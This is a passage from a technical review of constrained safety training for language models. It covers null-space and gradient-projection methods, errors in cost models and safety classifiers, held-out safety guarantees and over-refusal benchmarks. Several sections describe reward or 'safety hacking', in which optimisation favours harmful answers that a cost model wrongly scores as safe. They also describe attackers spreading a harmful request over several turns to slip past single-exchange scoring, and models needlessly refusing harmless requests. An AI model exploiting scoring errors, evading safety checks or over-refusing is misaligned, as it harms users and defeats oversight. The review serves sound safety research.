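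The constraint reduces accuracy much less on easier tasks. On SST-2, a test of judging whether a film review is positive, the constrained model was 95.7 percent accurate, compared with 97.3 percent for plain fine-tuning. It gave harmful responses 34.0 percent of the time, compared with 54.6 percent for plain fine-tuning.

Constrained fine-tuning preserves a model's existing level of safety, but none of the starting models was safe. After safety training, Qwen-3.5-9B gave harmful responses to 54.6 percent of the prompts and Llama to 78.6 percent, up from 43.4 and 55.3 percent before it. After constrained fine-tuning on GSM8K, the figures were 54.8 and 79.4 percent.

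Constrained fine-tuning did not preserve safety nearly as well when the starting model was safer. When Entesari and Fazlyab started from a version of Qwen-3.5-4B that a method called Antibody had made safer, harmful responses rose from 20.4 to 34.7 percent during constrained fine-tuning on GSM8K. They had tuned the settings on the other starting model, and they suggest that the safer model needed a tighter tolerance. They also suggest that the likelihood of a fixed set of safe responses does not capture all of the extra safety.

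SafeGrad may be the better choice when less of the data is harmful. With 5 percent harmful examples, it reached 62.3 percent accuracy on GSM8K math problems, and 41.5 percent of its responses were harmful. The chance constraint lowered the harmful share by about 3 points, to 38.6 percent, but its accuracy was about 23 points lower, at 39.5 percent.

The experiments also provide little evidence on whether limiting the share of failures works better than limiting the average, because no model in the comparison used the same correction with an average limit. On SST-2, raising the permitted share of failures (α) from 1 to 20 percent left harmful responses between 30 and 32 percent, with no clear trend.

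Each constrained update takes about twice as long as an ordinary one (282 against 137 milliseconds), because the safety gradient needs its own pass through the model. A version with a conventional multiplier avoids the extra pass. It did about as well on SST-2, but on GSM8K it gave harmful responses more often, 38.0 percent of the time against 30.3. Neither version learned any mathematics in the GSM8K comparison, where their accuracies were 15.5 and 14.0 percent.

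### Safety training in unused directions

The same idea can instead protect general ability during safety training. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called NSPO, which restricts safety training to directions that ordinary text barely uses.

Much of a language model consists of layers that multiply their inputs by a matrix of weights *W*. Let *K* hold the inputs that one layer receives when the model reads general text, with one column per token. If safety training changes the weights by *D*, the layer's outputs on that text stay the same as long as *DK* = 0:

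$$(W+D)K = WK + DK = WK$$

Changes that satisfy this condition lie in the null space of *K*. To find it, Niu and colleagues calculate the eigenvectors of *KK*ᵀ, which are the directions along which the inputs vary, and keep those with eigenvalues close to zero. If *Û* contains these unused directions, the corrected safety gradient is

$$G_{\mathrm{NSPO}} = G\,\hat U\hat U^{\top}$$

Suppose a layer has two inputs and general text produces only multiples of (3, 4). The unused direction is (0.8, −0.6), and projecting a safety gradient of (1, 0) onto it gives (0.64, −0.48). The projected update has no effect on general text, because 0.64 × 3 − 0.48 × 4 = 0. A harmful prompt that produces the input (1, 0) still gets 64 percent of the original change.

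In a real model, general text uses nearly every direction a little, so Niu and colleagues treat eigenvalues below 0.0005 as zero. They calculate the directions once, from 1,000 samples of everyday instructions, mathematics and code. They also prove that a small enough corrected update never makes the safety objective worse. They say the method preserves the model's general abilities, but the algebra shows this only approximately and only for the sampled text.

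### Which abilities survived

Niu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO, using a safety classifier as the reward. They compared NSPO with two versions of the same training, one without protection and one with a KL penalty. The unprotected models became safe but lost much of their general ability. Models trained with the KL penalty kept most of that ability but lost much of the safety, while those trained with NSPO kept both. This comparison best isolates the effect of the projection, but the paper gives the weight on the KL penalty as 0.1 in one place and 0.001 in another, so it's hard to know how strong that baseline was.

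The fuller results cover seven tests of ability. For Llama, they compare NSPO with DPO on safety labels, which has no separate protection for general ability beyond its usual link to the reference model:

| Test | Starting model | DPO on safety labels | NSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 63.8% | 57.8% | 63.6% |
| SuperGPQA, graduate-level knowledge | 23.2% | 21.1% | 22.5% |
| AlpacaEval, following instructions | 96.2% | 93.6% | 93.2% |
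| GSM8K, school mathematics | 75.4% | 62.6% | 76.4% |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 27.6% | 22.9% | 27.1% |
| OlympiadBench, olympiad problems | 5.7% | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 13.4% | 10.7% | 13.4% |
| Harmful answers on HarmBench | 7.5% | 5.7% | 0.2% |
| Harmful answers on SORRY-Bench | 34.2% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

NSPO preserved knowledge, mathematics and programming almost completely. Instruction following fell by 3 points, slightly more than under DPO. The mathematics samples used to calculate the protected directions came from GSM8K, so the good result on that test is the least surprising. The two methods also learned from different signals, DPO from labelled pairs and NSPO from the classifier.

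Qwen's abilities needed less protection, since DPO on safety labels lowered GSM8K accuracy by only 1 point. But DPO also raised the share of harmful answers on HarmBench from 13.8 to 18.3 percent. NSPO cut that share to 0.5 percent, and no ability fell more than about a point below its starting level. BFPO, a method that trains on helpfulness and safety data together, preserved abilities at least as well as NSPO on most tests, but was less safe on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench.

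In these tests, Safe RLHF cut Llama's GSM8K accuracy to 51.7 percent and raised harmful answers on HarmBench to 41.3 percent. Earlier studies found that the method made models much safer, so the settings, taken from its original code, probably didn't suit models that were already well trained. The seven ability tests leave out harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they don't show whether NSPO causes over-refusal.

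The projection adds little time to training. A training step on Llama took 85 seconds with it, compared with 81 without protection and 108 with the KL penalty, which needs a second model.

### Protecting against a few measured losses

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, protect a small number of measured abilities instead of a layer's outputs. They calculate the gradients of the loss on helpfulness data and the loss on truthfulness data, then remove those two directions from each safety update. Their comparison with unprotected training is clear because both versions used the same safety data and the same two stages, supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. Higher scores are better in every column.

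| Model | Training | StrongREJECT, safety | WildChat, safety | IFEval, exact instructions | SimpleQA, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 56.6 | 15.8 | 67.3 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unprotected | 99.9 | 59.4 | 43.3 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Protected | 94.5 | 45.8 | 57.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 44.8 | 16.0 | 64.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Unprotected | 95.5 | 65.8 | 51.9 | 0.5 |
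| Qwen2.5 7B | Protected | 97.1 | 63.6 | 64.0 | 3.0 |

With protection, Qwen recovered nearly all of its ability to follow exact instructions, with almost no loss of safety. Llama recovered a little over half of what it had lost and became noticeably less safe than the unprotected version. Qwen's MMLU score was also lower with protection, at 70.6 percent compared with 72.1 percent without it.

The protected directions change as the model does. In a test with DPO on Qwen, recalculating them every five steps kept the SimpleQA score at 3.4 percent. When they were calculated once, the score fell to 1.5 percent, no better than unprotected training. In the supervised stage, recalculating them raised training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. Mixing in 10,000 general examples took over 4 hours.

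In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) correct the safety gradient only when it conflicts with a reasoning gradient. They use the correction for chance constraints, but replace *g* with the reasoning loss and don't account for the distance to a limit. They train on reasoning problems at the same time, and report that models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters became safer without losing reasoning ability. When the conflict is severe, the correction removes most of the safety gradient, so they keep the reasoning examples that conflict least with safety. The constraint may therefore leave out the abilities that safety training threatens most.

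### Why a safe step may not be enough

All these corrections rely on a straight-line approximation of how the model will respond to a small update. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that this approximation gives false reassurance. Fine-tuning may begin in directions that don't affect safety, but the curvature of the task loss then bends its path towards directions that do. In the paper's analysis, the damage to safety grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time causes sixteen times as much damage. Measuring safety again at every step lets a correction respond to this drift, which it cannot do if it relies on directions calculated at the start.

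Choosing the directions is difficult too. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) examined five open models and found no region of the weights that affects safety alone. The directions that mattered most for safety amplified both useful and harmful behaviour. This could help explain why SaLoRA, which removes a fixed safety direction, was no safer than plain fine-tuning on GSM8K. It could also help explain why models trained with AsFT, which keeps updates close to the safety direction, stayed safe but learned no mathematics.

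Conflicting gradients may not be the main cause of the damage. Guo and colleagues found that harmless examples damaged safety to a similar degree whether they were chosen for strong gradient conflict with safety, for weak conflict, or at random. They trace the failure to the last layers, which turn the model's internal recognition of a harmful request into a refusal. That recognition seems to survive fine-tuning, since starting the model's answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase halved the rate of unsafe answers without retraining. A method that only removes conflicts between gradients could therefore miss much of the problem. This objection applies less to the chance constraint, which tracks whether the safe responses have become less likely, whatever the cause.

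## Whether limits met in training hold on new prompts

A model that meets its limit during training can still give unsafe or overly long answers in use. The cost model may score its answers wrongly, the model may behave differently on prompts unlike those in training, or the limit may not cover the kind of harm that occurs. Each problem needs its own remedy. For example, a more accurate cost model won't prevent harm that the limit doesn't cover.

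### How much harm a cost model can miss

Dai and colleagues trained a unified cost model on data from all three rounds of Safe RLHF to compare models from different rounds. It correctly classified 85.83 percent of test responses as safe or harmful, and it picked the more harmful of two responses 70.44 percent of the time. The accuracy of the separate cost models for each round dropped by about 11 points from the first round to the second, when red-team prompts were added to the data. The language model's answers had also become safer by then, which probably left fewer obvious cases.

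An accuracy of 86 percent isn't much help when harmful answers are rare. The table assumes the unified cost model is equally accurate on safe and harmful answers.

| Answers that are truly harmful | Answers flagged as harmful | Flagged answers that are truly harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.2% | 0% |
| 1% | 14.9% | 6% |
| 2% | 15.6% | 11% |
| 5% | 17.8% | 24% |

Cutting the true rate of harm from 2 to 1 percent lowers the flagged share by only 0.7 percentage points, so a slight difference in the rate of false alarms between two models can easily make the more harmful one look safer.

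Pandit and colleagues asked human experts to check their classifier and the Safe RLHF cost model on answers to 1,000 prompts. The experts judged that about 6 to 9 percent of the answers passed as safe were unsafe. The Safe RLHF cost model also rejected many safe answers. It passed only 94 of Safe RLHF's 1,000 answers, although the experts judged at least 714 of the 1,000 safe. One answer it scored as harmful called social engineering dangerous and unethical and told the user not to attempt it.

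### Whether optimisation exploits the errors

Optimisation can increase the damage from the cost model's errors, because it favours harmful answers that have a high reward and are wrongly given a low cost. If the errors were random, discarding every flagged answer would cut the harmful share from 2 percent to about 0.3 percent. But suppose a harmful request has two possible answers, a refusal with a reward of 0 and a harmful answer with a reward of 2, and the cost model mistakenly gives both a cost of −1. The costs then cancel when we compare the two answers in the formula for the constrained solution, whatever the value of λ. If the reference model gives the harmful answer 1 percent of the time, the trained model gives it 7 percent of the time with β = 1 and 36 percent with β = 0.5. Tightening the limit doesn't change this, because both answers have the same measured cost.

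Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, measured this effect when a system chooses among several answers from an unchanged model. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generate 256 answers to each of 714 adversarial prompts and discarded those that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, rejected. For each prompt, they picked the remaining answer that the first-round Safe RLHF reward model scored highest, and a separate classifier judged whether it was unsafe. The share of picks judged unsafe rose from 9.1 percent with one candidate per prompt to 13.4 percent with 256.

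In most of the failures with 256 candidates, safe answers had also passed the filter but an unsafe one had a higher reward, so the rise did not come from a shortage of safe answers. GPT-5 mini, which rated the picks for helpfulness and safety together, gave them lower ratings as the number of candidates grew, even though the reward kept rising. A different safety filter produced the same pattern with a smaller increase.

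Changing the reward model reversed the trend. With the same answers and filter decisions, a newer reward model called Skywork selected unsafe answers only 6.8 percent of the time when choosing among 256 candidates. The Safe RLHF reward model was trained on helpfulness rankings that disregarded safety, so it may give high scores to full answers to harmful requests. Separate labels make the two objectives clearer, but detecting harm then depends entirely on the cost model.

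This problem can occur even when average accuracy is high. Wachi and colleagues prove that, with enough candidates, an unsafe pick becomes almost certain if the harmful answers that pass the filter reach higher rewards than the safe ones, however rare those harmful answers are. Suppose 1 percent of all answers are harmful, pass the filter and score higher than any safe answer. The chance that at least one of them appears is 63 percent among 100 candidates and 99 percent among 500.

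A gentler selection rule, which limits how strongly the system can favour high-scoring answers, kept the rate closer to the original 9 percent with the Safe RLHF reward model. With Skywork, it did worse than picking the top answer (8.7 against 6.8 percent). During training, a KL penalty similarly slows the shift towards harmful answers that the cost model misses, but it doesn't remove those answers.

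The evidence from training itself is mixed. In the experts' check, 6.2 percent of the answers that the new classifier passed were unsafe for the model trained against it, compared with 9.2 percent for Safe RLHF. If the model had learned to exploit the classifier, its percentage should have been the higher one, although Safe RLHF's answers were less safe to begin with, which would raise its figure. Kim and colleagues' comparison of older and newer reward models did show signs of exploitation in helpfulness. A clearer test would repeat Gao and colleagues' experiment with a gold-standard cost model in place of their gold-standard reward model, to track true harm as training lowers the measured cost.

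Reward-based training has the same weakness, and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* describes the over-optimisation that results. A constraint reduces the pressure to exploit errors in the cost model when the average cost is comfortably within the limit, because the multiplier falls towards zero and training stops optimising against that model. The pressure returns at the limit, where an answer wrongly scored as very safe lowers the average cost and so allows harmful answers elsewhere.

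### From training prompts to new ones

A program can count tokens exactly, so measurement error does not explain why a model breaks a length limit on new prompts. LACONIC's main model exceeded its budget on the test problems, especially the hardest ones, perhaps partly because the tests allowed much longer answers than training did. L1 stayed much closer to its target lengths on mathematics than on other subjects.

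Per-prompt safety limits have sometimes failed to carry over to new prompts at all. Hounie and colleagues first trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. Their per-prompt limits changed how likely the model was to produce the unsafe responses in the training data, but on the test data the distribution of these probabilities was almost identical across the methods they compared.

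Memorisation may be one reason that limits met in training can fail on new prompts. A network with billions of parameters can meet a per-prompt limit by memorising that one example, without learning anything that applies to a similar request worded differently. Hounie and colleagues don't provide a theoretical bound on how far results from a finite training set carry over to new data.

Results improved after the switch to the filtered BeaverTails data, although the held-out prompts came from the same three categories of harm as the training prompts. Because the switch changed the data source, the range of harms and the quality of the labels at once, we can't tell which change helped.

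In another experiment, the limits carried over to new data but made no difference to accuracy there. Hounie and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on general preference pairs, using either per-prompt limits or SimPO. With per-prompt limits, the preferred response was more likely than the rejected one in 5 percent more of the training pairs than with SimPO. On the test pairs, the limits changed the gaps between the responses' log-probabilities, but both methods ranked the same number of pairs correctly.

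Models trained on rewards or preferences can fail on new prompts in the same ways. Per-prompt limits are easier to misunderstand, because their name suggests protection for every user's prompt, but training enforces them only on the training examples.

### Testing a limit before release

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* presents a method, HC-RLHF, that tests each trained model on data held back from training. It has four steps:

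1. Divide the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. Train a model on the first set under a pessimistic version of the cost limit.
3. Score the model's answers to the test set and calculate an upper bound on the true average cost.
4. Return the model if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise return no model and report "No Solution Found".

The bound comes from Student's t-test. With *m* test answers, an average cost of *c̄* and a standard deviation of *s*, it is

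$$U = \bar c + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here δ is the largest acceptable chance of passing a model that is really over the limit, and *t* is the matching value from Student's t distribution, about 1.28 for δ = 0.1 and a large test set.

Suppose the limit is 0 and 400 test answers have an average cost of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 6. The bound is −0.5 + 1.28 × 6/20 = −0.12, so the model passes. With only 100 test answers and the same average and standard deviation, the bound is 0.27, so the developer gets no model. The model may be just as safe, but 100 answers aren't enough to show it.

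The bound still concerns only the average, so many individual answers from a model that passes may be harmful.

The t-test assumes that the sample average follows a bell curve, which is reasonable for a large test set. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this assumption but requires a known minimum and maximum cost. If costs lie between −20 and 20, the margin in the 400-answer example grows from 0.39 to 2.15 and the model fails. With the same average, it would need about 7,400 test answers to pass.

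Training requires the average cost plus *K* standard deviations to stay within the limit, so that the model has a good chance of meeting the limit on the test set. *K* depends on δ, the batch size and the size of the test set. With batches of 64, 4,000 test prompts and the paper's recommended weights, *K* is about 0.69. If the standard deviation is 6, training has to bring the average down to about −4.1 to satisfy a limit of 0. The extra term also discourages answers with costs far above or below the average.

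In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B, a limit of 0 and δ = 0.1, every model that HC-RLHF returned met the limit on a large held-out dataset. This is consistent with the guarantee, but 30 trials can't rule out a true failure rate of up to about 10 percent, so they don't show that the method is much more reliable than guaranteed. Every candidate model also passed the safety test, so the trials don't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

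A second experiment trained Llama 3.2 3B once with each method at five limits:

| Limit on average cost | Safe RLHF | HC-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Met | Met |
| −4 | Met | Met |
| −7 | Met | Met |
| −9 | Missed | Met |
| −12 | Missed | Met |

HC-RLHF's stricter training limit could explain this difference. A developer could get a similar margin from Safe RLHF by setting a lower limit, but would have no rule for choosing how low to set it.

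GPT-4 also compared the two methods' answers to 100 unseen prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's answer more helpful on 55 prompts and less helpful on 30. It rated HC-RLHF's answer less harmful on 46 prompts and more harmful on 29. The rest were ties. The advantage in harmlessness could be due to chance.

A more serious problem is that HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on rankings of harm, which leave the zero point arbitrary. So a guarantee that the average cost is below zero doesn't show that the answers are safe on average, even if the cost model ranks every pair correctly.

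Developers can also weaken the guarantee by retraining and testing again after a model fails. If ten models are each just over the limit and each has an independent 10 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 65 percent. A developer who does this needs new test data or a stricter value of δ.

The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Suppose a model's average cost is −1 on ordinary prompts and 10 on attacks. If attacks make up 1 percent of prompts, the average across all prompts is −0.89. If attacks rise to 10 percent, the average becomes 0.1, which exceeds a limit of 0 even though the model hasn't changed. Users may also rephrase harmful requests to get past the model's defences.

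LARA has the same problem when it calculates λ from a small set of prompts. Chittepu and colleagues warn that the calculation may be sensitive to a mismatch between those prompts and the ones in actual use. They choose λ cautiously from resampled data, which allows for chance variation, but resampling can't produce a kind of prompt that the original set lacks.

A developer could also apply the held-out test to a model trained on a single reward and get the same statistical guarantee, provided that the test answers played no part in the training. Reward-based training has no stated limit to test against, but the developer can add one afterwards.

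### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

A limit on harm doesn't restrict needless refusals, and the way developers label harm can encourage them. Pandit and colleagues label an answer unsafe if it contains information that someone could misuse, whatever the user's purpose. This makes the labels more consistent, but an answer gets the same label whether a locksmith or a burglar asked for it.

XSTest measures the resulting trade-off with 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. The table combines Kim and colleagues' results with the human judgements that Pandit and colleagues collected.

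| Study | Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 15.5% |
| Kim and colleagues | SafeDPO | 12.4% | 0% |
| Pandit and colleagues | Safe RLHF | 11.6% | 10.5% |
| Pandit and colleagues | Switching penalty and new classifier | 10.0% | 4.5% |

The two results for Safe RLHF differ too much to treat either as typical of the method. The studies used different versions of the model and different judges. In the second study, the new method's advantage on harmless prompts comes from only four prompts, and its advantage on harmful ones from twelve.

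Constrained training doesn't always cause more refusals than training on preferences alone. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a model trained with Safe RLHF refused slightly fewer harmless prompts than one trained with DPO on harmlessness labels. In Meta's tests with a larger model, one constrained version refused fewer harmless requests than the ordinary PPO version, and another refused more.

A developer can add a second limit on over-refusal, but it needs suitable examples, which the ordinary instructions used by Hounie and colleagues rarely provide. They cite two over-refusal benchmarks, XSTest and OR-Bench, as evidence of the problem but report no results on either. Training on some harmless requests that sound alarming and testing on others would show whether the second limit works on such requests, where it matters most.

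### Deliberate attacks

Meeting a limit on one set of harmful prompts gives only modest protection against new attacks. After the first round of Safe RLHF, the model handled most of the existing safety prompts well, but red-teaming still found successful attacks. Safe RLHF also did badly on Pandit and colleagues' unseen jailbreak prompts. RePO's Alpaca model was much less safe on prompts about physical dangers than on prompts from its training dataset.

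Reward-trained models are not consistently weaker than constrained ones on new prompts. In Meta's tests on adversarial prompts, PPO with one combined reward was in the middle of the range of results for the constrained versions. The choice of attacks in the training data may matter as much as the form of the objective.

Some attacks also fall outside the setting where developers apply the limit. Safe RLHF trains on single exchanges, and Dai and colleagues list longer conversations as future work. If an attacker spreads a harmful request over several turns, a cost model that scores one exchange at a time can rate each answer as harmless. A reward model trained on single exchanges has the same weakness, and developers would have to score whole conversations to fix it.
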